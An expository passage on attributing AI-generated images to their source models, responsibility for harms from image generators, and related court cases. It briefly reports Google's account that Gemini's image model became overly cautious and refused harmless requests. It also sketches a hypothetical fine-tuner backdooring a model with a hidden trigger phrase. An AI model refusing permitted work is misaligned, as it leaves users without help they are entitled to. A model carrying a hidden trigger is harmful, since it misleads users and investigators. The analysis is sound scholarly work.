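In *Detecting Image Attribution for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models in RGB and Beyond*, Xu, Zhang and Shi (2024) trained a classifier to identify the source of a picture, which could be any of 12 text-to-image generators or a real photograph. It was right for 90.03% of test pictures, and for 90.96% when it also received the prompt. Random guessing among the 13 sources would be right 7.69% of the time. One of the researchers, who had long experience with generated images, sorted 650 pictures by source and got 37.23% right. We can't infer much about people in general from one person's score, but it shows that the task is hard.

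The classifier mostly confused related models, such as Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.0, or two versions of Midjourney. It also confused images from a single model run with two steps and with four. Another classifier identified which of ten seeds had produced an image, with an accuracy of 98.80% for Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 99.94% for SDXL. Presumably the same starting noise leaves a similar mark on different images, but a real investigator would have to consider far more than ten seeds.

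Livne, Jevnisek and Avidan (2026), in *Scalable Black-Box Model Attribution for Images*, use a small convolutional network with about 6 million weights. It cuts a picture into 64×64 patches, gives each patch p a score for every candidate model, and combines the scores:

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\Bigl(\sum_i w_i\,f(p_i)\Bigr)_k$$

Here f(p_i) is the list of scores for patch i, and the weights w_i make every pixel count equally where patches overlap. The method attributes the image to the model k with the highest total score. It was right for 98.9% of pictures from 25 generators, and for 95.0% in a harder collection of pictures from the internet made by 27 generators. The patches are too small to show much of a scene, so the method must rely mostly on local texture.

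Besides texture, rough colour and brightness can help identify the model that made an image. In *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same prompts to four leading open models. Their classifier identified the source of every test picture correctly, and 38 measurements of texture were enough for 99.76% accuracy. When trained on the pictures shrunk to 2×2 pixels, the classifier still reached 84.74%. Four pixels can hold only rough colour and brightness, not traces of upsampling, so the models must also differ in what they tend to draw. Captions of the pictures also suggest this, with FLUX.2 favouring warm backgrounds, HunyuanImage sunlit ones and Qwen-Image dark and green ones, although the prompts had asked for none of these.

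People recognized little of what the classifier had learned. Peng and colleagues showed 69 participants nine sample images from each of two models and asked them to sort ten new ones by model. They averaged 62.61% correct, against 50% for guessing. A second group, told to compare style, texture and background, averaged 71.64%. The hint put part of what the classifier had learned into a form people could use, which most explanations of these networks don't do.

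### New models, new subjects and compressed files

High scores often depend on test pictures that resemble the training pictures. When Xu and colleagues trained their classifier on pictures of ordinary scenes and tested it on surreal ones, accuracy fell from 89.04% to 69.24%. *ImageAttributionBench* (Mou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 31 generators. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 89.7% when trained on every kind of subject, but averaged 22.1% when trained on only one kind, such as cats or bedrooms, and tested on others.

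Compression is a separate problem. JPEG files save space mainly by discarding fine detail, which is where many fingerprints lie. Mou and colleagues compressed the test pictures at two quality settings, with these results (accuracy in %):

| Method | Original files | JPEG quality 65 | JPEG quality 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-Net | 96.8 | 16.0 | 13.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.7 | 77.3 | 60.3 |
| RepMix | 90.0 | 89.8 | 81.0 |
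| Omni-DFA | 97.2 | 96.1 | 83.8 |

HiFi-Net, which relies on high-frequency detail, is nearly useless after ordinary compression, while Omni-DFA loses about one point. Accuracy on clean files therefore doesn't predict which method will work on a picture from social media. Livne and colleagues included compressed, blurred and resized pictures in training, which lowered accuracy on clean files only from 98.9% to 98.0% and kept it high under most single kinds of damage. They never combined two kinds, though, and a reposted picture may go through several. Editing also lowers accuracy. When Xu and colleagues had an SDXL tool redraw up to 15% of each picture, accuracy fell from 90.96% to 64.96%, while Photoshop's tool lowered it only to 88.21%. They suspect that SDXL's tool makes pictures look like the output of SDXL, which was one of the 13 possible answers.

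A classifier that must choose from a fixed list will give a wrong answer for any model that isn't on it. Peng and colleagues trained a classifier without images from HiDream and then tested it on HiDream's images. It assigned 93.34% of them to FLUX.2. An investigator who relied only on the classifier could blame the wrong company.

Livne and colleagues let their network reject a picture if its top two scores were close. They trained it on 17 generators and tested it with 10 more. It averaged 0.875 out of 1 on a combined measure of naming known models and rejecting unknown ones. It did worst on fine-tuned models, which people make by training an existing model further on their own pictures. These keep the original model's fingerprint, so the network confidently attributed their pictures to a related model. Adding the 10 new generators took about two minutes of further training, after which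 accuracy was 93.3% on the original 17 and 85.1% on the new ones.

An investigator who has many images from a model can test whether it was fine-tuned from a known base model, and from which one. *Identifying Provenance of Generative Text-to-Image Models* does this by comparing the distribution of the model's images with those of known base models. The method could help a company show that a rival product derives from its model, but it can't identify which model made a single image.

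### Can a detector explain its verdict?

Someone accused of passing off a generated picture as a photograph will want reasons, but most detectors output only a score. Most research on explaining detectors concerns whether a picture was generated, which is a simpler question than which model made it.

Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, asked 100 people to mark the suspicious places in generated pictures and write down what was wrong with them. They then applied 16 heat map methods to several detectors and measured how much the heat maps overlapped with the marked places, where 1 would be a perfect match. The best combination of method and detector reached 0.47 for comments about visual quality and 0.22 for comments about nonsense writing in the picture. The researchers conclude that detectors rely on combinations of low-level features rather than on single flaws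 that a person could name.

A heat map can be accurate and still match people's reasons poorly, as it should when the detector relies on texture that people can't see. Poletti and colleagues deliberately measured only how well the maps suited people, and relied on the publications that introduced each method for the maps' accuracy. The tests with randomised weights described earlier were one way to check that accuracy.

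Multimodal language models, which accept pictures as well as text, can explain their verdicts in readable sentences. However, *Beyond Generation* (2026) describes models that justify a verdict with a distortion the picture doesn't contain, and *Defake-o3* (2026) finds such explanations often vague or hallucinated. These models also tend to be less reliable detectors, according to *HEDGE* (2026). The system in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026) separates detection from explanation by fixing the verdict first, then training a second model to put the detector's internal features into words. The explanation can't make the verdict worse, but it is still the kind of after-the-fact account Rudin warns about, and someone would still have to check that the features it describes determined the verdict.

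### Watermarks

A developer can avoid this guesswork by adding a pixel watermark to each image. A program spreads a string of bits, such as a number that identifies the model, over the finished picture as changes too small to notice. A matching detector reads the string back and accepts a near match, because cropping or compression may corrupt some of the bits.

Suppose the string has 48 bits and the detector requires 41 of them to agree. If each bit read from an unmarked picture is a coin toss, the chance of a false match is

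$$\frac{1}{2^{48}}\sum_{i=41}^{48}\binom{48}{i}\approx 3.1\times10^{-7}$$

or about 1 in 3.2 million. If a company gives each of 100,000 customers a different string and checks a picture against all of them, the chance of at least one false match rises to about 3%. Naming a customer therefore needs a longer string or a stricter threshold than naming the company.

A pixel watermark is a separate step after generation, so a person who runs an open model at home can simply leave it out. The alternative is to train the mark into the decoder of a model such as Stable Diffusion. The developer first trains an extractor E that reads bits from pictures, and then adjusts the decoder D to minimise

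$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{bits}}\bigl(E(D(z)),\,m\bigr)+\lambda\,\mathcal L_{\text{image}}\bigl(D(z),\,D_0(z)\bigr)$$

where z is a compressed code, m the chosen string and D₀ the original decoder. The first term rewards pictures from which the extractor reads m, and the second keeps them close to what the old decoder would have produced. After this, the mark is part of the decoder's weights, and no separate step exists to skip. Someone with the weights can still replace the decoder or train it further.

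If a checker finds the mark, the picture probably passed through that decoder. The decoder never receives the prompt, so the mark can't reveal it. If someone edits a photograph with a tool that uses the same decoder, the result will also carry the mark, even though most of the scene is real. In principle, someone could also copy a mark onto a picture from elsewhere. A missing mark proves even less because, as Livne and colleagues note, watermarks depend on the provider's cooperation, and most images in circulation don't have one.

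### Signed records

A provenance record is attached to the image file rather than hidden in the pixels. The main standard is C2PA, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe and Microsoft. The software that makes or edits an image lists statements about it, such as that a certain AI model generated it and that a certain program later cropped it. The software adds a hash, a short number computed from the file's contents that changes if anyone alters them. It then signs the record with a secret key, and a certificate links that key to an organisation.

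A checker recomputes the hash and tests the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the record belongs to this file, nobody has altered either since the record was signed, and the holder of the key signed it. This is more reliable than a classifier's score because it relies on cryptography rather than on resemblance to past examples.

But the signature only shows who made the statements, and the signer may be mistaken or lying. A camera's signed record can be accurate even when the photograph is of a screen showing a generated image. Records are also easily lost, since a screenshot creates a new file and many websites strip such data from uploads. A missing record therefore doesn't show where a picture came from, even where the law requires companies to mark what their models generate.

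Neither a watermark nor a signed record establishes who wrote the prompt. At best, they contain an account number, and the account may be shared or stolen. To identify the person, an investigator would usually need the company's logs of prompts and accounts. If the model ran on someone's own computer, such logs may never have existed.

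## Who is responsible when no one can explain the image

A watermark may identify the model that made an image, and a company's logs may identify the account that requested it, but neither is enough to establish who is to blame if the image does harm. The user may have asked for something innocent, the company may have tried to prevent such images, and nobody may be able to explain how the weights produced this one. Some philosophers would conclude that nobody is responsible for it.

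### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the best-known version of this argument. He assumed that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the maker and the user share this control. A man who burns down his house with a candle is responsible for the fire, because he knew what candles do. If the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. Sometimes nobody is responsible. If a technician on Earth steers a vehicle through a sandstorm on Mars with a 20-minute radio delay, and it falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, and society bears the loss.

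Matthias argued that learning machines make it much more common for nobody to be responsible for a harm. One of his examples is an elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted the delay because the elevator has changed its own settings since it left the factory. Neural networks add to the difficulty because people can't read what a trained network has learned and must infer it from tests. Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

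Applied to image generators, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an image only if she controlled and could foresee what it would show.
2. Nobody controls or foresees the particular image that a trained network makes.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for that image.

### Control before and after generation

The second premise is weaker for image generators than for elevators. Matthias was most concerned about machines that keep learning while people use them. The weights of a released version of Stable Diffusion don't change with use, so its developer can test the exact network that the public will run. Still, neither the developer nor the user can tell what image a new prompt will produce.

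Unlike a faulty elevator, which does its damage at once, a generated picture usually does little harm until someone shows it to other people, so the user can look at it first. A user who posts a defamatory picture could not foresee it when she wrote the prompt, but she knew what it showed when she posted it. A company that sets up a program to publish pictures without anyone looking at them has chosen to skip that check.

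A user may not recognise that an image nearly copies a photograph or shows a real stranger's face. Some images also do harm before anyone publishes them, for instance when a child asks for a cartoon and sees something frightening. In these cases, responsibility has to depend on what the people who built and ran the system could have foreseen.

### One image and a kind of image

People seldom foresee exactly what harm they will cause. A driver who speeds past a school doesn't know which child he might hit, but he can foresee the kind of accident, and that is enough to blame him. The first premise is therefore too strict if it requires foresight of the particular image.

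Suppose, to use invented figures, that a service makes 10 million pictures a day and one in 10,000 is harmful, or about 1,000 a day. A random sample of 30,000 pictures, 0.3% of one day's output, has about a 5% chance (0.9999³⁰⁰⁰⁰) of containing no harmful ones. Testing such a sample would therefore very probably reveal the problem, even if the testers didn't understand the network. The test works only if its prompts resemble real requests and the testers can recognise the harm. To recognise copying, they also need the training images, which the developer has.

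Matthias considered statistical knowledge and rejected it in a footnote. Even if 97% of elevators work almost perfectly, he wrote, that doesn't guarantee that a given elevator will make no mistakes. That is true of a single elevator, but the decision to run a service can be judged by its overall rate of harm. Nobody at the company can foresee which picture will do harm on a given day, but whoever decided to run a service that harms about 1,000 people a day had both control and foresight. Matthias accepted something close to this when he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive elevators without proper warnings. He treated this as a separate point, but for image generators it covers most of the cases that people complain about.

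He also argued that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler programs can't handle tasks such as diagnosing lung cancer where no specialist is available. This argument is much harder to make for a website that makes pictures, so its owner has less excuse for imposing a known risk on strangers.

A known error rate can also serve as an excuse. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical system that detects skin cancer with a promised accuracy of 94%. If it performs as promised, its developers can call every wrong diagnosis expected. A company could similarly call its 1,000 harmful pictures a day unavoidable in a statistical system. Whether that excuse is good depends on what the company could have done to prevent them. In the experiment from *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, removing near-duplicates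 from the training set reduced copying but did not end it. A developer who skipped that step could hardly call the extra copies unavoidable, but might have a fair excuse for some of the others.

The foreseeable harm must also be specific enough to suggest a precaution. Developers can foresee that some generated picture will upset someone, but they can do little with that knowledge. If they know that captions attached to heavily duplicated training images tend to produce copies, they know what to change.

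### The people along the chain

Several people or companies usually contribute to one image, which makes it harder to tell who is at fault. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described this in 1996 as the problem of many hands, and revisited it in 2022 with Cooper and colleagues. In her view, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting wrongly. In a large project, the person whose action led directly to the harm is often not the one who made the important decision.

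| Contributor | What they decide | What they can usually know |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset compiler | Which images and captions to collect | Whether the collection has many duplicates or private pictures |
| Developer | How to train, filter, test and release the model | How often test pictures are copies or otherwise harmful |
| Fine-tuner | Which pictures to add and which safeguards to keep | What the added pictures show and why they are there |
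| Host | Who may use the model, and whether to filter or rewrite prompts | What people request and complain about |
| Prompter | What to ask for and when to stop trying | Their own purpose and what the picture shows |
| Publisher | Where the picture appears and with what label | Who will see it and how they may take it |

One company can fill several of these roles, and someone who runs an open model at home may be its host, prompter and publisher. The roles also affect each other. If the host rewrites prompts, the prompter has less control over the picture than she thinks.

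Nissenbaum described three other barriers to accountability. Developers treat errors as inevitable "bugs", people blame the computer, and companies keep ownership of their software while refusing liability for it. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since the bullet plays a part in the death but has no intentions. All four barriers hide who is at fault without showing that nobody is. Cooper and colleagues think that tracing harms through models that other companies have reused and adapted is a solvable technical problem.

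Blame can also fall on the wrong person. An article on AIhub describes the "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for the person who takes the blame when an automated system fails. For image generators, this is often the user, whose name is on the post.

A generator might draw criminals with dark skin because of a slightly unbalanced set of training photographs, careless captions and a filter that nobody tested on this subject. Each contributor's fault could be small, while the stereotype reaches millions of people. This is a more convincing example of a responsibility gap than a single surprising picture, and it could occur even if everyone understood the network perfectly.

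### Several gaps, or none

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci divide responsibility into culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. They argue that a system can weaken one of these without weakening the others.

Culpability is blame for wrongdoing, which is what Matthias had in mind. Moral accountability is the duty to explain one's reasons to other people. Public accountability is the same duty for officials, who owe an explanation to citizens, as a police force would if it published a generated portrait of a suspect. Active responsibility is the forward-looking duty to make sure the system does no harm. Engineers fail in it if they believe other people's safety is not their business, or if they know it is but lack the skill or courage to act.

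Opacity weakens moral accountability most. If a woman finds her face in a stranger's generated picture, the company can apologise and pay her and still be unable to tell her why it happened. Opacity has less effect on culpability, because people can be to blame for using a system they know they can't predict. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict its behaviour. They are less sure about blaming the engineers, who have less say in such decisions.

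They conclude that explainable systems are neither sufficient nor necessary to close the gaps in responsibility. An explanation may come long after the event and make sense only to a few experts, so it doesn't show that anyone could have prevented the harm. They propose instead that organisations make sure at least one person involved understands what the system can and can't do, and knows they may rightly be blamed for what it does. A company that makes an image generator could do this now, without waiting for better research on its network.

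Other philosophers think that the gap is harmless or that the idea is confused. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Simpson and Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. Nobody is culpable in such cases, and society accepts this. Simpson and Müller think society can accept learning machines on the same terms if the risk to each person is as low as technology allows. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that engineers have long-established standards of care for bridges, while people still disagree about what reasonable care means for AI. They also object to letting technical experts decide how much risk is acceptable. This objection is especially strong for image generators, because how much risk of sexual or defamatory images a society should tolerate is hardly an engineering question.

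*Responsibility gaps and technology* (2025) traces responsibility gaps to the way we think about responsibility rather than to advanced technology. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the present concept defective and proposes two narrower ones, epistemic responsibility gaps and control misalignments. Whichever terms people use, they should distinguish cases where nobody is at fault from cases where someone is but has not been identified. The two look alike from outside, but the second seems far more common for most generated images.

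### Credit and blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that credit for AI-generated work is harder to earn than blame. People can deserve blame for recklessness or negligence without meaning harm, while credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice. Someone who spends ten seconds on a prompt may therefore deserve full blame for publishing a harmful image and hardly any credit for a beautiful one. The researchers expect "achievement gaps", in which people produce useful work that is nobody's achievement. They mostly discuss text, but their reasoning also applies to images.

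To find out whether the public agrees, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in four countries. Participants read about Robin, who wrote a blog post by hand, with a standard language model, or with one fine-tuned on Robin's own writing, then skimmed and published it. The post turned out to be either very useful or full of harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100. The table gives the change in points compared with writing by hand.

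| Country | Credit, standard model | Credit, personal model | Blame, standard model | Blame, personal model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −18.5 | −4.2 | +11.4 | +13.2 |
| United States | −24.7 | −7.2 | +5.5 | +2.7 |
| China | −11.8 | −6.7 | −3.1 | +2.2 |

Robin lost a statistically significant amount of credit for using a standard model in all three countries. The loss with a personal model was smaller and not statistically significant in any of them. Only British participants clearly blamed Robin more for using AI. The table omits Singapore because a programming error spoiled the comparison group there. Participants everywhere gave more blame for the bad post than credit for the good one, even when Robin had used no AI, so the asymmetry doesn't depend on AI. The survey measured what people think Robin deserves, which may differ from what Robin does deserve. It also asked about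 blog posts, which readers can check in ways that viewers can't check a picture.

### A near-copy, a sexual image and a claim of authorship

A user who asks for a harmless subject can receive a near-copy of someone's photograph, as happened to the user who wanted a flower made of fire. The user had no reason to suspect this, so they have done nothing wrong, at least until someone points out the resemblance. The developer could not have predicted this copy but could have foreseen copying in general, at least after researchers published examples in 2022. It had the training images and could have removed duplicates, varied the captions or compared outputs with the training set before showing them. If it did none of this, it is to blame. If it did everything feasible and a copy still got through, there may be no one to blame, a gap in culpability of the kind that Simpson and Müller accept for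 bridges, though the photographer may still deserve payment.

A man who requests a sexual image of a real person can't foresee the exact pixels, but he asked for this kind of picture, and the result shows what he wanted. He meets both of Matthias's conditions for responsibility as fully as someone who commissions the picture from a painter. If he had asked for an ordinary portrait and received a sexual one, he would be blameless unless he kept or shared it.

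The guilt of the man who typed the request doesn't clear everyone else. A fine-tuner who trained the model on photographs of the person depicted, or removed its safeguards, made the harm easier to do. A host can foresee such requests because other hosts have already received them. According to Michigan Public (2024), Google tuned Gemini's image generator partly to avoid the violent or sexually explicit images of real people that earlier generators had made. The developer of an open model can't watch what people do with it on their own computers, but it can decide what to filter from the training data and how to test the model before release. Holding the developer responsible doesn't reduce the man's responsibility, because blame doesn't have to add up to a fixed total.

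An artist who claims authorship, by contrast, wants to be responsible for the image. If she typed "a quiet harbour at dusk" and kept the first result, she chose little more than the subject, and in the view of Porsdam Mann and colleagues she deserves little credit. If she instead drew a sketch, fine-tuned a model on her own paintings, rejected 300 versions and painted over parts of the last one, she still could not predict what each run would produce. But a painter who pours paint onto a canvas cannot predict the result either, and people credit him for setting up the accident and choosing which result to keep. The survey suggests that the public would give her more credit for using a model trained on her own work.

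A person who makes a picture with an image generator shares the credit with the people who made the training images. Together, those images determine what the generator can draw, even if no single one matters much, so some credit for a good picture of a harbour belongs to the thousands of people who photographed and painted harbours. Nobody has a good method for dividing that credit. If the person claims the picture as her own, she can't consistently call it the machine's work when someone points out that it is defamatory.

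### Google's Gemini images

Google's Gemini app began generating images of people in early February 2024. Users soon found that it drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings and apparently refused to draw white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Google paused the feature after about three weeks. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, apologised on the company's behalf in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024).

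Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity* quotes two causes that Google gave. Google had tuned the feature to show a wide range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious over time than Google intended, and refused harmless requests.

The first cause was a human decision. "Tuning" could mean further training, which changes the weights, or instructions that alter a user's prompt before it reaches the image model, here Imagen 2. Either way, people at Google chose the aim and didn't allow for prompts where it shouldn't apply. A unit-by-unit account of how Imagen 2 drew a Viking's face would not change this. Testers could have found the fault much as the public did, by asking for some historical scenes and looking at the results.

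The second cause is closer to what Matthias described, because nobody at Google chose the extra caution. Saying that the model became cautious also resembles blaming the computer, a habit Nissenbaum warned about, because Google decided how to train and test the model and when to release it. The chief executive, Sundar Pichai, seems to have seen the failure as procedural. In a note to staff quoted by Michigan Public, he promised better launch processes, evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave), none of which requires an explanation of the network.

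This is Google's account of its own failure, and outsiders can't inspect the system to check it. Something inside Imagen 2 may also have contributed. But Google accepted responsibility without explaining any individual image, and few people would have thought it reasonable to wait until it could. Android Central's *Google explains what went wrong with Gemini's AI image generation* reports that Google also warned that the tool might still make inaccurate pictures, so Google can hardly claim that it didn't foresee them.

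### When an explanation would change the verdict

Records of what people did are usually more useful for assigning responsibility than an explanation of the network. In *AI Explainability Explained* (2025), the law firm Debevoise uses its own cover picture as an example. An employee made the picture with ChatGPT in 20 minutes on 16 July 2025. The firm could list her prompts, the drafts and the colleague who approved the final version, but it could not explain why the picture had that font and those colours, or which training data had influenced it. Debevoise argues that this hardly matters for a cover picture, and notes that people can't fully explain their own decisions either. If the cover had defamed someone, the same records would show who had reviewed and approved it.

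An explanation matters more if it would move the blame from one contributor to another. When a generator keeps drawing surgeons as men, for example, the cause could be in any of several components, which may come from different companies. Here too, investigators can try simpler methods before studying the units, such as reading the rewritten prompt in the host's logs or replacing one component to see whether the pictures change.

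Responsibility is harder to assign when a model has hidden behaviour. Suppose a fine-tuner trains a model to draw a certain politician in handcuffs whenever a prompt contains an obscure phrase. Random test prompts would almost never include the phrase, and a user who typed it by accident would seem responsible for the image. If researchers could find the trained response inside the network, they could clear the user and blame the fine-tuner. The fine-tuner's training files would show the same thing, but he has good reason to delete them.

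Explanations can also remove an excuse. Lei and Yao almost eliminated nudity on their test prompts by suppressing a few features. If a method like this proves reliable, a company that ignores it can no longer say that such pictures are unavoidable. Nobody is at fault for failing to use the method before it existed. Cooper and colleagues describe the same shift in ordinary software, where better tools for finding errors have turned some "inevitable" bugs into signs of negligence.

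Explaining the network would add little to the verdict on the man who wanted a sexual image. For the near-copy, the most important evidence is the training set and the developer's test results. For the artist, it is her sketches and rejected versions. A company that tested its model can produce the results and defend its decision to release the model. If it didn't run tests, it can't use the network's opacity as an excuse, because it could have run them without understanding the network.

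## What courts and regulators require when the model is opaque

Opacity matters in court when one side has to prove something about the inside of a model and can't. That side loses, so the result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. The EU has changed that burden for some claims. In most disputes over generated images, the parties have relied on other evidence, such as training records, company emails and the images themselves.

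### Do the weights contain copies?

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England for training Stable Diffusion on millions of Getty's pictures without permission. Getty dropped its main copyright claims near the end of the trial, so the High Court's judgment of 4 November 2025, *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, covers only part of the complaint.

English copyright law applies to copying in the UK. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability didn't deny copying the pictures for training but said it had done so elsewhere. Some of its staff worked in the UK, so Getty had reason to suspect that some copying had happened there. But the training process was complicated, Stability had kept limited records, and Getty had not followed up the gaps in the right way before the trial. Stability's witnesses testified that all the training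 ran on servers abroad. Getty had the burden of proof and no evidence of copying in the UK, so it gave up the claim. The opacity of the company's records, rather than of its network, affected the outcome, and a log of which machines had stored which files would have settled the matter.

The remaining copyright claim was about importing an "infringing copy". Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, an imported article counts as one if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty accepted that the weights of Stable Diffusion contain no photographs. It argued that this didn't matter because making the weights had involved copying photographs onto servers, which would have been unlawful in the UK.

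The judge, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith, agreed with Getty that an article can be intangible, such as a file in cloud storage. But she held that an infringing copy must have contained a copy at some point. She drew on a 2004 case about a memory chip that held Sony's data for a fraction of a second and was an infringing copy only during that time. The model's weights had changed in response to the photographs but had never contained a copy of one, so they were never an infringing copy.

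Getty called Hany Farid, who studies image forensics, as its expert on the technology, and Stability called Thomas Brox, who is known for creating the U-Net. Brox compared the LAION-5B collection of images, about 220 terabytes, with the 3.44 gigabytes of weights in the first versions of Stable Diffusion. The weights are about 64,000 times smaller, so they can't store all the training images.

The size of the weights shows that the model can't store its whole training collection, but it could still store some individual pictures. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* reports about a hundred copies of training images extracted from Stable Diffusion. At 100 kilobytes each, they would fill about 0.3% of the model's 3.44 gigabytes. The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training images, most often because of duplicates in the training data. But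 Getty neither claimed nor presented evidence that the model had memorised any of Getty's photographs, so the judge didn't have to decide whether weights that can reproduce a photograph contain a copy of it.

The Munich Regional Court faced that question the same month, in a case about a language model. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT could repeat the lyrics of nine popular German songs almost word for word. According to Mondaq's *AI And Copyright*, the court compared the lyrics in the training data with the output and found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form. It held OpenAI liable both for the lyrics in the model and for those in its answers, and ordered it to pay compensation.

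Close agreement between input and output was enough, without anyone having to locate the lyrics in the weights, because a language model is very unlikely to produce a whole verse by chance. A claimant with a near-exact copy of a photograph could make the same argument. It would be weaker for a generated picture that shares only a sofa or a pose with a training image, because people disagree about what counts as copying in such cases.

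The two judgments are easier to reconcile than their results suggest, because in London both sides agreed that the model stored no copies, while in Munich the claimant had outputs that showed memorisation. The courts may still disagree, however. The English judge described the weights as purely the product of learned patterns and features, and a court that takes this view might not count a pattern as a copy even if the model can reproduce the same photograph from it on request. A case about memorised photographs would test this.

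In the High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025), the judge gave Getty permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, calling the issue a pure question of law "on which the minds of reasonable lawyers may differ". She also had the order record that Getty had abandoned its training and output claims, so that nobody could later say the court had ruled on them. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* announced a Court of Appeal hearing due in November 2026. Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court*, dated 23 November 2026, still refers to the appeal as current.

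If Getty wins, a model trained abroad on unlicensed pictures could be an infringing copy as soon as someone downloads it in the UK, whether or not its weights have memorised anything. But the judge found that people who use a model through Stability's website import nothing, because the model stays on servers abroad. A win for Getty on this claim would therefore affect models that people can download, which outsiders can also inspect, but not models whose weights a company keeps secret on a foreign server.

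### Who answers for an infringing output?

Getty had more success with its trade mark claims. Stable Diffusion sometimes put a distorted grey Getty or iStock watermark across a picture when the user hadn't asked for one. One user who requested a Japanese temple garden complained that about half the results had something like Getty's watermark on them. Another got a watermark from the prompt "photo of two girls hugging".

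Getty had to prove that each version of the model had produced at least one picture with a watermark in the UK. The experts agreed that it would be hard to work out how often watermarks appear, because prompts influence the output in complicated ways and a reliable estimate would need an enormous number of pictures. Getty didn't need that estimate, because Stability had not argued that the number was too small to matter.

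Stability mainly argued that users are responsible for what they generate, as its terms of use stated. Farid testified that a longer prompt gives the user more control, but never complete control. A model never trained on pictures of dogs won't draw a dog, no matter how often the user asks. In Photoshop, by contrast, the user places every pixel.

The judge rejected Stability's argument that users controlled when a watermark appeared. From version 2 onwards, Stability had trained the models itself and had chosen the training data and any filters. Both sides also agreed that no customer wants a watermark, since it spoils the picture. She concluded that Stability was the only party with any meaningful control over the watermarks.

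This reasoning does not require an explanation of any single image. The experts attributed the watermarks to training pictures that contained them, and Brox supposed that Stability had failed to remove them all. For one early version, the developers filtered out pictures that a detector rated more than 50% likely to have a watermark, but some watermarked pictures remained. The judge held Stability responsible for what went into the model, much as Matthias's critics would hold a developer responsible for a kind of image it could foresee.

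Stability pointed out that Getty's lawyers had accepted that people who request child abuse images are criminally responsible for them. The judge distinguished this deliberate misuse from the watermark cases, because those people seek the image, whereas a watermark can appear when nobody has sought it. A user's responsibility for an output can therefore depend on what the user was trying to get.

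Liability can also depend on where the user found the model. University researchers in Germany published the first versions of Stable Diffusion on their own pages. Stability had supplied computing power and helped with the work, but the judge found that it had not published those files. Getty had also given up any argument that the company was jointly liable with the researchers. Stability therefore wasn't liable for watermarks from those downloads, though it was answerable for watermarks from the same versions on its own services.

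Getty succeeded only on some of the watermarks. The judge refused Stability permission to appeal that finding, and noted that all the model versions involved had been retired by then.

Getty is also suing in the United States, where most of the training took place. Mondaq's *Trademark Law Meets Generative AI* reports that on 23 April 2026 a federal court in California refused to dismiss the trade mark claims. The court found it plausible that distorted watermarks would confuse people about where an image came from, and treated the generated images as goods that Stability distributes. At this stage a court considers only whether the claims could succeed if the allegations are true, so the decision doesn't establish that anyone was confused.

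The artists in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, also in California, make the broader claim that Stable Diffusion itself contains their works in some form, and that anyone who distributes the model therefore distributes copies. In August 2024, Judge William Orrick let the main copyright claims proceed. The artists had cited a statement by Stability's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them.

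That is a ratio of 50,000 to 1, close to the one Brox later used in London to show that the weights could not store the training images. The artists drew the opposite conclusion from nearly the same ratio. Brox's reading describes the network much better, since no known method could recover every image from a file of that size. But at an early stage of a lawsuit, the artists needed only a plausible allegation, and a company's boast about its own model was enough to support one.

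Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, another image generator, in June 2025. Their complaint sets generated pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Shrek beside the originals, which avoids the question of what the weights contain. The studios also argue that Midjourney could block these characters, since it already blocks some violent and sexual content. Midjourney has replied that its training is fair use, an exception in American copyright law, and that its terms make users responsible for respecting other people's rights.

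Anyone can recognise a picture of Darth Vader, so opacity doesn't help Midjourney dispute that there was copying. It might help a little on who did the copying. American courts usually require some deliberate act before they hold a company directly liable, and Midjourney can argue that the user performed it by typing "Darth Vader". The studios can answer that Midjourney made the picture from the user's two words. Neither argument requires anyone to know which units in the network produced the helmet. Copyright infringement in the United States doesn't require intent, so a user who gets a copy by accident may be liable too, although courts can reduce the damages.

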